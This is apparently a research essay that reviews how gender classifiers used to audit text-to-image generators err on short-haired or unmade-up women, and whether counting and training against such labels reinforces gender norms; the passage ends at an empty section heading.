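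Lyu and colleagues attribute the error to the discarded images, but part of it probably comes from how few images were left. CLIP-Prob kept about 1,000 clear images, or roughly three for each prompt and generator. With three images, the absolute score can only be 1/3 or 1, and a balanced generator would average 0.5. The filter may also have removed one gender more often than the other, but the small numbers would raise the score even if it hadn't. Seshadri and colleagues had less of this problem because they generated 500 images for each prompt and occupation.

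An overall score can also be accurate because errors on individual prompts cancel out. MiVOLO's bias score for Stable Diffusion XL was 0.93% too high, which was closer to the true score than FairFace's. But its signed scores for individual prompts were off by 0.158 on average, compared with 0.092 for FairFace. A researcher who wanted to know how the generator draws lawyers or teachers would do better with FairFace.

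Lyu and colleagues then built a combined method, CLIP-Enhance. It removes images without a clear face or with more than one prominent person, crops the rest to the person, and labels the crop with CLIP. Its bias scores were within 1.23% of the annotators' for all three generators. They designed it after studying the other classifiers' mistakes on these same 6,000 images, so it might do worse on new ones. It was still less accurate on women (92.38%) than on men (98.95%).

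### What correction can't fix

CLEAM and CLIP-Enhance bring the score closer to the one the raters' labels would give. Any correction that matched those labels perfectly would also reproduce the raters' gender norms.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images of doctors. To nearly everyone, 600 look like men and 300 look like women, and the other 100 are androgynous. One panel of raters labels the androgynous figures men and finds 30% women, an imbalance of 0.40. A second panel labels them women and finds 40% women, an imbalance of 0.20. A third excludes them and finds 33% women among the rest, an imbalance of 0.33. A researcher who measured $a$ and $b$ against any of these panels could correct the classifier's count to match that panel's.

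Lyu and colleagues took an approach close to the third panel's. They put an image in the low-quality group when their two annotators couldn't agree on a figure's gender, even if the picture was sharp. The true score excludes such figures, so a classifier that removes them counts as more accurate.

Teo and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels used to train classifiers may themselves be biased. More labels from the same panel would make its estimate more precise, but the three panels would still disagree. To choose among them, a researcher needs a reason to prefer one, such as its resemblance to the pictures' audience.

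## Which visual features decide the label

All seven classifiers that Lyu and colleagues compared mislabelled women more often than men. Critics say this happens because the software recognises conventional looks, such as long hair and lipstick, and mislabels people who lack them. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of a picture and checking whether the label changes.

Three kinds of visual feature decide the label: facial structure (the shape of the jaw, brow, nose and cheekbones), styling (hair, make-up and clothes) and context (everything else in the picture, including pose and background). The critics' objection is strongest for styling and context, because a woman can cut her hair or stand on a football pitch without anyone taking her for a man.

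### Background, pose and colour

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for cues to gender in two widely used photo collections, COCO and OpenImages. They hid part of every picture and trained neural networks to separate pictures labelled "female" from pictures labelled "male". They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "female" picture as more female than a random "male" one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for COCO.

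| What the network could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's white silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
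| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The average colour of a picture helps predict the label. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up and have lighter skin. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and hair dryers and handbags with women. People labelled female also filled more of the frame, taking up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

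Meister and colleagues go too far, at least for ordinary pictures, when they conclude that the "gender" such a network predicts is a nearly incoherent concept because it may amount to the gender of whoever is most likely to hold an umbrella. They trained each network on altered pictures, so the results show which cues are available, not which ones a network relies on when the whole person is visible. Removing the background lowered performance by less than one percentage point. When the person was visible, the network's confidence rose for people in unexpected settings, such as women playing tennis.

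Context probably matters little for FairFace and DeepFace, because they crop the picture to the face. It could matter more when CLIP or a vision-language model labels a whole scene, especially if the figure is small or facing away.

### Skin colour or hair?

The best-known test of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They ran three commercial classifiers on portraits of parliament members from three African and three European countries. According to Balestrio's summary, the classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women went above 30%. The companies then updated their systems and substantially reduced the gap, so these figures are out of date. The cause of the gap is still relevant, because the darker-skinned women differed from the lighter-skinned women in more than skin colour.

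IBM had made one of the three classifiers. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, assembled a close copy of the portrait collection and looked for the cause of the unequal accuracy. IBM's classifier labelled 98.5% of the light-skinned women correctly but only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women. The researchers then lightened or darkened the skin in each portrait without changing anything else. Lightening corrected the label for only 5 of 212 dark-skinned women with one method and 9 with another. Darkening caused an error for at most 2 of 296 light-skinned women.

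Hair length made a much bigger difference to the classifier's accuracy.

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%, against 46%), so some of the apparent effect of skin colour was an effect of hair. But the table still shows a gap between the two groups at each hair length, and by these figures the difference in hair length explains less than a third of the overall gap.

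Muthukumar and colleagues trained further classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, and the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women remained. One of these classifiers was right for 80.6% of the light-skinned women and 66.3% of the dark-skinned women. The researchers also trained a network on CelebA, the celebrity collection, and searched for the smallest part of each face that was enough to produce its label. For women this was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red. For men it was the nose and forehead. They think the network may have learned from celebrities' make-up, and they describe lipstick as a stereotyped basis for recognising a woman.

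### Changing the hair on generated faces

Women with short hair may also differ from other women in age or make-up, so comparing real people can't isolate the effect of hair length. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used generated faces to avoid this problem. They worked at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon sold a gender classifier, but they tested classifiers they had trained themselves.

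The researchers generated faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN. Paid workers rated 5,000 faces, and the researchers used the ratings to find which changes to the generator's input numbers altered hair length, skin tone or gender. At first, shortening the hair also made the face look more masculine, so they adjusted the change for each feature to affect the others as little as possible. They then made eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, one face for each combination of short or medium hair, pale or dark skin, and male or female appearance.

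Five workers rated each face for every feature, and their ratings served as the correct answers. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or were rated near the middle of the gender scale, leaving only those the workers clearly saw as men or women.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested one classifier trained on CelebA and one trained on FairFace's photographs. Both made more errors on women with short hair than on those with longer hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. Make-up, facial hair and age also affected the errors. The hair-length result is the best evidence here for the critics' claim, because the workers had no trouble recognising the short-haired women as women.

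Hair length made almost no difference for men, which the critics' claim doesn't predict. The generator may be responsible, because it often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the beard could have kept the label at "man". Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that the generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. They hadn't asked the workers to record earrings, so they couldn't correct for them.

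Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports related evidence from photographs of real people. The photographs are from FHIBE, a collection Sony released in 2025 that covers nearly 2,000 paid participants from more than 80 countries. Some AI models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her/hers", and Sony linked this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. Engadget doesn't specify what task the models performed, so the finding may not concern gender classifiers.

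FHIBE, the dataset introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, would still suit a direct test. According to the article's supplement, participants reported their own pronouns, with "they" and "ze" among the options, and described their hairstyle by length and by whether they wore it up or down. Researchers could therefore use the pronouns to check a classifier's errors for each hairstyle without relying on an observer's guess about gender, although pronouns are not the same as gender identity.

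### Changing only the make-up

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a way to find which parts of a face a classifier depends on. A program covers one small square of the face at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then averages the results over many photographs. A gender classifier trained on CelebA depended mainly on the corners of the eyes. The researchers had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to matter most, and they suspected that eye make-up explained the result.

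To check, they collected a few pictures of people with and without eye make-up. In every case, the classifier became less confident that a man was male when he wore it. It also became less confident that a woman was female when she wore none, but the drop was smaller. Sometimes the change reversed the label, especially for East Asian men. The experiment was small and the paper doesn't report how often labels changed, so the results show only that make-up can change a label.

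People may depend on some of the same areas. Researchers darkened parts of a few photographs and asked around 150 participants to judge gender in them. Participants made more mistakes when the darkened areas were those identified by the researchers' own method than when they were those identified by three other methods.

Make-up can also mislead researchers about what their software has learned. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) re-examined a set of eye images that researchers had used to predict gender from the texture of the iris. Just over 60% of the women's images showed mascara or eyeliner, and none of the men's did. A network trained on these images recognised a larger share of the women who wore cosmetics than of those who didn't. The difference was greater when the images showed the whole eye.

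Some cues aren't part of a familiar gender norm. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a search for realistic edits that would reverse a classifier's label. The edits repeatedly made men's hair blond to change the label to "female" and darkened women's hair to change it to "male". Few people would take a dark-haired woman for a man, so the classifier had probably picked up a pattern in its training photographs. The edits may also have changed other features, so hair colour alone might not have reversed the label.

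Doh and Karagianni describe how Ada Ada Ada, a transgender artist, ran the same kind of test on her own face. In 2021, she found that changing her expression, head tilt, hair and beard could change the gender that software gave her.

### Faces generated as "happy" or "unattractive"

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the 2026 study with the happy and unhappy women, changed many features at once. It examines "algorithmic lookism", which is software treating people differently because of their appearance. The researchers used the prompt "front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]" with the attributes attractive, happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy, with their opposites, and with no attribute. For each of these 11 options and each of three races (Asian, Black and White), they generated 200 images of men and 200 of women with both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium,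 or 13,200 images per model. They then cropped every image to the face.

The researchers first checked whether the generators link good qualities with good looks. They used two neural networks to turn each face into a vector and measured its distance from the "attractive" and "unattractive" faces of the same race and gender. Faces generated as happy, intelligent, sociable or trustworthy were closer to the attractive ones, and faces generated with the opposite traits were closer to the unattractive ones. "Attractive" here means whatever the generator drew in response to the word, because nobody rated the faces.

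They then ran InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace on the faces and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt. For women from Stable Diffusion 2.1, InsightFace was right for 76.2% of the "intelligent" faces but only 32.8% of the "unintelligent" ones. DeepFace's figures were 64.0% and 18.5%. The problem persisted with the newer generator, where InsightFace was right for 12.3% of the "unhappy" women and DeepFace for 9.7%. For "unhappy" Black women, InsightFace was right for only 1%.

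The differences between groups were large even without an attribute in the prompt.

| Generator and classifier | Asian women | Black women | White women | Men (lowest and highest group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, InsightFace | 90.0% | 39.5% | 57.0% | 86.0%, 90.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace | 61.0% | 32.5% | 56.0% | 99.5%, 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, FairFace | 100% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 100%, 100% |
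| Stable Diffusion 3.5, InsightFace | 98.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% | 83.0%, 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace | 77.5% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, FairFace | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100%, 100% |

InsightFace's accuracy on neutral women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 is uncertain. The paper's main text gives it as 80.9%, but the figures for the three races average only about 62%.

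FairFace labelled 91.3% of the "unhappy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, while DeepFace did so for 11.3%. The two programs therefore disagreed on at least 80% of these pictures. FairFace also labelled nearly all the men correctly, so it wasn't simply calling everyone a woman. The generator must have drawn the women differently enough from the men for FairFace to separate them, so most of the disagreement probably comes from InsightFace and DeepFace misreading the women, rather than from the generator drawing men. Human raters would still have to confirm that the faces look like women to people.

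It is harder to tell which feature caused the other two classifiers' errors. The "unhappy" women in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images looked sad, but they also looked older and less groomed, and wore no make-up. Any of these differences could have changed the label.

Smiling, youth and grooming may make classifiers more likely to label any face "woman". This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that classifiers fail to recognise women who don't meet a beauty standard. If classifiers just had trouble with unattractive faces, they should also have been less accurate on men with negative attributes, but some were less accurate on men's faces generated with positive attributes. If the simpler explanation is right, the classifiers have learned a norm about women and are most likely to mislabel an unsmiling woman without make-up.

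### Facial structure matters too

Facial features matter as well as styling. Vicki Bruce and colleagues found in 1993 that people could judge sex accurately from faces with the hair hidden. Doh and Karagianni list the features that psychologists have found to contribute to this judgment, including the nose, jaw, eyebrows and cheekbones, and note that no single feature is decisive.

Software can also label gender without using hair. Muthukumar and colleagues trained two classifiers that did not use hair, and the better one was right for at least 95% of the men and at least 95% of the light-skinned women. Make-up was still visible, so this doesn't prove that the classifier relied on facial structure.

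The psychologists' finding may not carry over to generated faces, which have no actual sex for viewers to identify, so an experiment can show only whether viewers agree with one another or with the prompt. Structure and styling are also harder to separate, because a generator learns them together. When Balakrishnan and colleagues first tried shortening the hair on their generated faces, the faces also became more masculine. If viewers agree that a generated figure is a woman even when her hair is hidden, that might be partly because the generator gives long-haired figures softer faces.

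None of these studies asked people to judge generated faces with both hair and make-up removed. Researchers could run this test with faces from current generators and give the classifiers the same pictures. If people's labels still matched the gender in the prompt and the classifiers' labels didn't, the classifiers would be relying on styling more than people do.

### What happens to the count

Evidence on short hair, make-up and expression suggests that a classifier's errors cluster on certain faces. Corrections based on its average accuracy can then fail, and its labels can show differences between prompts or generators that don't exist.

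Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of men and women for both "a happy person" and "an unhappy person", and DeepFace labels them as accurately as it did in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. DeepFace would label about 34% of the happy people and 6% of the unhappy people as women. A researcher using these labels would report that the generator associates unhappiness with men, although the whole difference came from the classifier. This particular problem doesn't affect Weinmann's finding that the word "competent" sharply reduced the share of women, because a person labelled those images.

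Comparisons between generators can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two generators each draw 500 men and 500 dark-skinned women, but one gives all the women long hair and the other gives them all short hair. With the accuracies of IBM's 2018 classifier, and no errors on men, the classifier would count 460 women from the first generator and 375 from the second. The imbalance would be 0.08 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the second would look about three times as biased because it departed from the convention of long hair for women.

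These results also bear on Gupta and Brown's finding, based on DeepFace's labels, that 76.4% of the figures from four versions of Stable Diffusion were men. DeepFace mislabelled about half of the neutral women from Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of those versions. If it had done as badly on all of Gupta and Brown's images, the true share of women would have been close to half. But it would also have got about 11 of the 50 labels in their hand check wrong, and they disagreed with only 2. Their main result therefore still holds, but it depends much more on that small check than it seemed to when so large an error looked implausible.

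Balestrio also used DeepFace. A tendency to label women as men can't explain why Google's generator appeared to draw mostly women, but it could have somewhat inflated the share of men for OpenAI's generator.

Such errors may stay rare as long as generators draw few unconventional people, and the way some generators are trained could help keep that number low. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied StyleGAN3's discriminator, the half of the model that scores how real a face looks during training. Given photographs of real people, it scored men with long hair as less real than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair lowest of all. Training with this discriminator could make a generator less likely to draw such men. Grissom and colleagues didn't measure whether it does, and Stable Diffusion's models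 don't learn from a discriminator in this way.

Researchers can look for the problem by recording hair length, make-up and expression in their hand-labelled sample and calculating the classifier's accuracy separately for each feature. The sample needs enough short-haired women for this, so a random selection of 50 images is too small. The two-classifier comparison described earlier is a precaution that takes less work, because people label only the faces on which the classifiers disagree.

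## Whether the measurement reinforces gender norms

Critics say that labelling generated faces both relies on gender norms and strengthens them. For labelling to strengthen these norms, it would have to make some people's beliefs or some generator's pictures more conventional. The criticism is older than realistic text-to-image models and began with software that classifies real people.

### Where the criticism comes from

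In 2018, two papers examined automatic gender recognition, the branch of computer vision that builds gender classifiers. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers from seven leading journals and conferences for three assumptions about gender. Fifty-five papers treated gender as having only two categories, 42 as something a person can't change, and 35 as something visible in the body. One paper mentioned a photograph labeled "female" and the suspicion that it showed "a man in a wig".

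Keyes also read 12 papers by researchers who had used such classifiers, mostly to study social media. None mentioned transgender people or discussed the limits of the definition of gender built into the software. Keyes argued that researchers whose tool returns only two genders will produce findings that presuppose two genders, and will be tempted to exclude people the tool can't classify.

Keyes read the papers alone and often had to infer their assumptions from passing remarks. This matters most for the claim that gender can't change, which many papers didn't discuss. It hardly affects the finding about two categories, because a paper's list of labels usually shows whether it used only two.

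Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. The interviewers described uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, and asked participants how they would feel if the software got their gender wrong. Seven thought this would be worse than the same mistake by a person, three about the same, and three better. One of the seven explained that "people you can correct". Two participants expected transgender people to start judging themselves by the software's standards.

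The participants were a small group, recruited mainly through Facebook, and they were reacting to imagined situations. They were also responding to software that classifies the participants themselves, so only the claim about norms could apply to generated faces.

### The argument in five steps

Combined with the more recent work of Dong and Wang, these papers suggest an argument about generated faces that has five steps.

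| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gender labels follow conventional looks | Shown for several classifiers |
| An official count gives those conventions authority | Plausible, but untested for generated faces |
| The method discards unconventional faces or forces them into a category | Shown |
| Training a generator against the labels makes its faces more conventional | The incentive follows from the mathematics of one common method, but the effect on faces is untested |
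| The pictures change viewers' beliefs or later training data | Shown for viewers' beliefs in the short term, untested for training data |

A critic doesn't need all five, because if published counts change how readers think men and women look, the method reinforces norms even if no developer uses the results. The claim that the method makes generated pictures more stereotyped is more ambitious and depends on what happens in training.

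The tests with short hair and make-up support the first step. Viewers often rely on the same features, and a label that follows them then accurately records perceived gender. But Balakrishnan and colleagues' classifiers made more errors on short-haired women whom human raters clearly saw as women, so a classifier's criteria for labelling someone a woman can be narrower than viewers'.

### Does an official count give conventions authority?

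Dong and Wang base this part of the argument on the philosopher Judith Butler, who describes gender as a repeated performance. On this account, people act in response to expectations about men and women, and their actions reinforce those expectations. A man who cuts his hair short because men have short hair gives other men the same reason to do it. But repetition also leaves room for change, because if enough men grow their hair long, people stop seeing long hair as a sign of a woman.

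Dong and Wang argue that software leaves less room for this. Suppose a patient mistakes Sam, the nonbinary doctor with cropped hair and a tie, for a man. If Sam corrects the patient, the patient may be less sure about the next doctor who looks like Sam. But if a classifier labels Sam's photograph "man", objections won't move its decision boundary, the line between the faces it labels "man" and the faces it labels "woman". That boundary stays fixed until a developer retrains or replaces the software.

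Some transgender people use gender classifiers to check whether strangers would see them as the gender they are. Dong and Wang point out that these users can change their faces to suit the software but cannot change its standard. The standard can also become outdated. A researcher who uses FairFace in 2026 applies judgments that paid workers made in 2019 or earlier.

However, a fixed boundary can be easier to change than a human opinion. A researcher can switch to another classifier in an afternoon, or add "unclear" to the question for a vision-language model. People's ideas about gender can take decades to change, and 15 raters who share a norm may all be equally sure of it. But it matters that researchers and developers can make these changes, while people who look like Sam usually can't.

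Not everyone treats a computer's judgment as authoritative. Some of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said a mistake by software would hurt more than one by a person, because computers seem objective. Two others, one of whom imagined thinking "this machine is stupid", would see the mistake as a flaw in the technology and judge its designers.

There is better evidence that a method gains authority among researchers. Keyes quotes a paper that justified its use of Face++ by citing earlier researchers who had called it reliable. None of the 12 papers that used such software questioned how it defined gender, so each new study could pass that definition on unexamined. A free program that returns "Man" or "Woman" for any picture can also set the standard definition simply because it is easy to run. Gupta and Brown thank the developers of DeepFace for helping to make their large evaluation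 possible on consumer hardware.

Many researchers who test image generators now write that their labels describe perceived gender, which is an improvement on the silence Keyes found. It isn't known whether readers notice the qualification, or whether an audit changes their idea of what a man looks like. To find out, researchers could give one group an audit with labelled example faces and another group the same text without the faces, then ask both to sort ambiguous faces into "man", "woman" and "unclear". If the first group used "unclear" less often, the labelled faces would have made its members more willing to assign a gender.

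### What happens to faces that don't fit

Published studies show how the method treats unconventional faces. Lyu and colleagues excluded figures when their two annotators disagreed on gender, even if the picture was sharp. Other researchers don't give the labeller a way to express doubt. For example, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), which tests a method for correcting bias, asks BLIP-2, "Does the person look like a male or a female?"

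For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and paid 6,392 people to label the faces as female, male or non-binary. The coders chose "non-binary" in 2% of their judgments. The researchers excluded those judgments and collected new ones until every face had three labels that were either "male" or "female".

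The 2% of labels is probably too small a share to affect the conclusions about overall gender balance. All three coders agreed on 91% of the images, but because each face received three labels, the 2% could have involved as many as 6% of the faces. The final data also do not distinguish faces that nobody doubted from faces that a coder had first called non-binary.

For generated faces, the small number of unclear cases is a weaker defence, because their rarity may itself be a bias.

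### How a set of stereotypes can get a perfect score

Suppose two generators each draw 100 doctors. The first draws 50 men with short hair and suits and 50 women with long hair and lipstick. The second draws a wider range of people. Viewers see 40 of them as men and 40 as women, and can't agree on the other 20.

A classifier with two labels gets every figure in the first set right. In the second set, it labels 10 of the 40 women "man" because they have short hair and no make-up, and 2 of the 40 men "woman" because they have long hair. It labels 14 of the 20 unclear figures "man" and 6 "woman". In total, it labels 62 figures in the second set "man" and 38 "woman".

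| | Stereotyped set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| What viewers see | 50 men, 50 women | 40 men, 40 women, 20 unclear |
| What the classifier returns | 50 men, 50 women | 62 men, 38 women |
| Bias score from the classifier's labels | 0 | 0.24 |
| Bias score from viewers' labels, without the unclear figures | 0 | 0 |

The varied set does worse in the third row because the classifier's mistakes are mostly women labeled as men. Lyu and colleagues found the same skew in all seven classifiers they tested. If the errors were evenly divided, the varied set would also score 0. If the varied set had contained mostly women, the same skew could have made it look more balanced than it was.

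Better software can't fix the problem in the last row. Even when every label agrees with what viewers see, the varied set scores no better for its variety, so a developer choosing between the two generators by this score would have no reason to prefer the second.

Chakraborty and colleagues generated a real example of a balanced but stereotyped set of pictures. They requested one man and one woman for each random seed in each of 20 occupations, with four generators, so counting the men and women would have shown almost no bias. But the men more often held the tools of the job, such as the hose or the mop, and the women looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator. The average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years.

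Defenders of counting can fairly answer that a count is only meant to show who appears, and that other measures can show how they appear. This defense holds if researchers report the result as a balance of men and women, but not if they call the generator "unbiased" or "fair" based on the count alone.

### Training a generator against a classifier

A bias score describes a generator, and it influences the generator only when developers use the score, or the classifier used to compute it, to decide how the generator should change.

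The most direct way to do this is to include the classifier in training. The developer generates a face, decides that it should be a woman's, and asks the classifier for the probability $p$ that it is one. Training then adjusts the generator to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the result is from the goal. A common choice is

$$L=-\log p(\text{woman}\mid\text{image})$$

The loss is close to 0 when the classifier is nearly certain that the face is a woman's, and it grows as $p$ falls. To see how strongly it pushes on different faces, let $z$ be the classifier's score for "woman" minus its score for "man", so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss is then

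$$\frac{dL}{dz}=-(1-p)$$

The slope is always negative, so a higher score for "woman" always reduces the loss.

| Classifier's probability of "woman" | Label in a count | Loss | Strength of the push, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Woman | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 90% | Woman | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | Woman | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A count records all three faces as women, but training puts the most pressure on the 55% face to change, even though its label is already the one the developer wants. If lipstick or longer hair raises the classifier's confidence, the generator can reduce its loss by adding them to a face that viewers would already have recognised as a woman's.

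This incentive comes from the choice of loss, so developers can avoid it by instead penalising the distance between the average probability in a batch and 50%. That loss would be zero for a hundred androgynous faces with a probability of 50% each, and also for 50 faces confidently classified as men and 50 confidently classified as women.

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, used a classifier to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained the classifier on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which lipstick is a strong sign that a face is not labelled "Male". In each round, the generator produced 24 images and the classifier estimated the gender of each face. A program then assigned target genders to make the batch roughly half men and half women with as little change as possible, and the researchers applied the loss above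 to each face and its target.

Two further losses limited the changes. One kept each new picture similar to the one the original model would have generated from the same noise. The other kept the faces realistic by pulling each one toward the most similar real photograph. In the gender experiment, those photographs also came from CelebA, so celebrity looks could influence the result in two ways.

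Across 50 occupations that the researchers hadn't used in training, the method reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.67 to 0.23. With 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance. The researchers measured the gap with a different classifier from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the generator had merely learned the training classifier's quirks.

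The program leaves out any face whose target gender is less than 80% certain, which weakens the push on ambiguous faces. With 24 faces ranked from most masculine to most feminine, this excludes the middle four, because random variation in the target mix could give them either target gender. Once the output is close to balanced, those four will usually be the most ambiguous faces in the batch.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using a face classifier to define men and women risks marginalising people with atypical faces. They add that a generator's own representation of the groups might be just as stereotyped, and that they know of no fully satisfactory solution.

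Newer methods often leave the classifier out of training. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds directions in the generator's internal numbers that correspond to gender in each profession, then shifts the numbers along those directions during image generation, without retraining the generator. It handles only two genders because its dataset of biographies has only two. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a way to produce a series of images with a mix the user chooses, such as half men and half women, and warns that its classifier may be unreliable.

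In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) made 12 versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and trained each version on pictures the generator had produced for that combination. Their system picks one version at random for each request, which gave nearly equal numbers of men and women without a loss that rewards a classifier's confidence. But every face comes from a version trained only on "male" or only on "female" pictures, so the system has no version for anyone in between.

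Even if a developer doesn't use a classifier in training, they may try several versions of a generator and keep the one with the best bias score. This also favours faces that the classifier labels as intended, but the developer can only choose among the versions they made. It isn't publicly known whether companies train commercial generators against gender classifiers.

### Do corrected faces become more stereotyped?

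Training against a gender classifier creates an incentive to make faces more stereotyped, but no one seems to have tested directly whether it has that effect. The existing evidence is indirect, and not all of it supports the critics.

Results from Shen and colleagues complicate the prediction. When they retrained the U-Net, the network that removes noise from the picture, the classifier began confidently assigning one gender to some faces that looked to people like the other. The loss rewards any face that the classifier labels as the intended gender, even if the face doesn't look conventional for that gender. The researchers therefore recommend retraining the parts of the model that interpret the prompt.

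They also trained a version on prompts about sports and personal descriptions as well as jobs, all together. Judged from the images alone, this version seemed more likely to produce faces that blended male and female characteristics, which is the opposite of what critics would expect. Perhaps the pull toward the original picture kept some faces between the two genders.

Chakraborty and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side, about pose and activity instead of faces. They tested Fair Diffusion, a method that steers a generator toward or away from features that a user lists. Their main score measures how much more closely the pictures of women match the way generators usually depict women. Fair Diffusion cut this score from 0.42 to 0.02 in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it had reversed some stereotypes, and these cancelled out the others in the score. When the researchers added up the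 sizes of the differences regardless of direction, those linked to particular jobs came to 129% of their original total.

A correction can bring a score close to perfect while leaving stereotypes in place or creating new ones. This doesn't show that gender labels cause the stereotypes, because the prompts named the gender and Fair Diffusion was following a list of poses and activities.

Chakraborty and colleagues' correction method removed 58–72% of these job-related differences, more than any other method they tried. They deliberately left hair length, facial hair and make-up uncorrected, treating them as part of what the user asked for, and recorded them only to check that the corrected picture still showed the requested gender. A woman in a corrected picture may be repairing the machine instead of smiling at the camera, but the method isn't designed to give her short hair or less make-up.

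To test this directly, a researcher would generate faces from the same prompts and random seeds before and after training a generator against a classifier. Raters who don't know which version made a face would judge how masculine or feminine it looks and record its hair, make-up and clothes. The researcher should compare women only with women and men only with men, since the correction is supposed to change how many of each there are. If the women generated after training had longer hair and more make-up than those generated before, the critics would be right about that generator. Repeating the test with a loss based on average probability would show whether the push toward confidence was responsible.

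### What the pictures do to viewers

More stereotyped pictures would reinforce norms only if they influenced people. Several experiments suggest that pictures change what people believe, at least briefly.

Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google. One group looked up images of occupations, another looked up written descriptions of them in Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men). The average strength of these associations was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the others, which didn't differ from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations. People who had read about models rated the job −0.32, while those who had looked at pictures rated it −0.62.

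The researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair women with the arts and men with science. The image group showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later. The immediate difference between the image and text groups wasn't statistically significant. The researchers treat these results as only suggestive because of doubts about the test's reliability.

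The pictures in that study came from a search engine. AlDahoul and colleagues ran similar experiments with generated faces. In one, participants saw six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors and then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are men. Some saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. Compared with people who saw no pictures, the all-male set raised the estimates and the mixed set lowered them. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said the pictures came from an AI system or an artist.

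Two of their other experiments fit the critics' argument more closely, because they varied how people looked but not their gender. Participants who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than participants who saw no pictures. Those who saw men with more varied facial hair gave lower estimates. The other experiment, with Middle Eastern women and headcoverings, had the same pattern. A uniform set of generated faces can therefore change what people expect a group of men or women to look like.

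The design probably made these effects larger than they would be in daily life. Participants had to describe a particular feature of every picture, such as the person's gender or facial hair, before giving an estimate. They gave the estimate immediately afterwards, and most of them had little other information about the subject. Someone scrolling past AI-generated pictures of accountants pays much less attention to each one, though they may see many more of them.

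People can also pick up bias from other kinds of AI output. In experiments reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who interacted with biased algorithms made more biased judgments in perceptual and emotional tasks.

There is less evidence that generated pictures change later generators. Weinmann and colleagues include this step in their proposed loop but didn't test it. Output also follows training data less closely than the loop implies. AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women among 88,714 faces from a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, yet the generator drew men 65% of the time when prompted with "a photo of a person". More stereotyped pictures in the training data might make the next generator more stereotyped, but the effect may not be proportional.

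The experiments on viewers also support the case for counting. In the study of accountants, mathematicians and tailors, the balanced sets made people less likely to see these jobs as male. The researchers used two gender categories to build the system that made those sets, and a gender classifier to check its output. If a count leads a developer to make a system show more women as mathematicians, it may weaken a norm about who does mathematics, even while the pictures reinforce a norm about how women look.

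### Three objections to the argument as a whole

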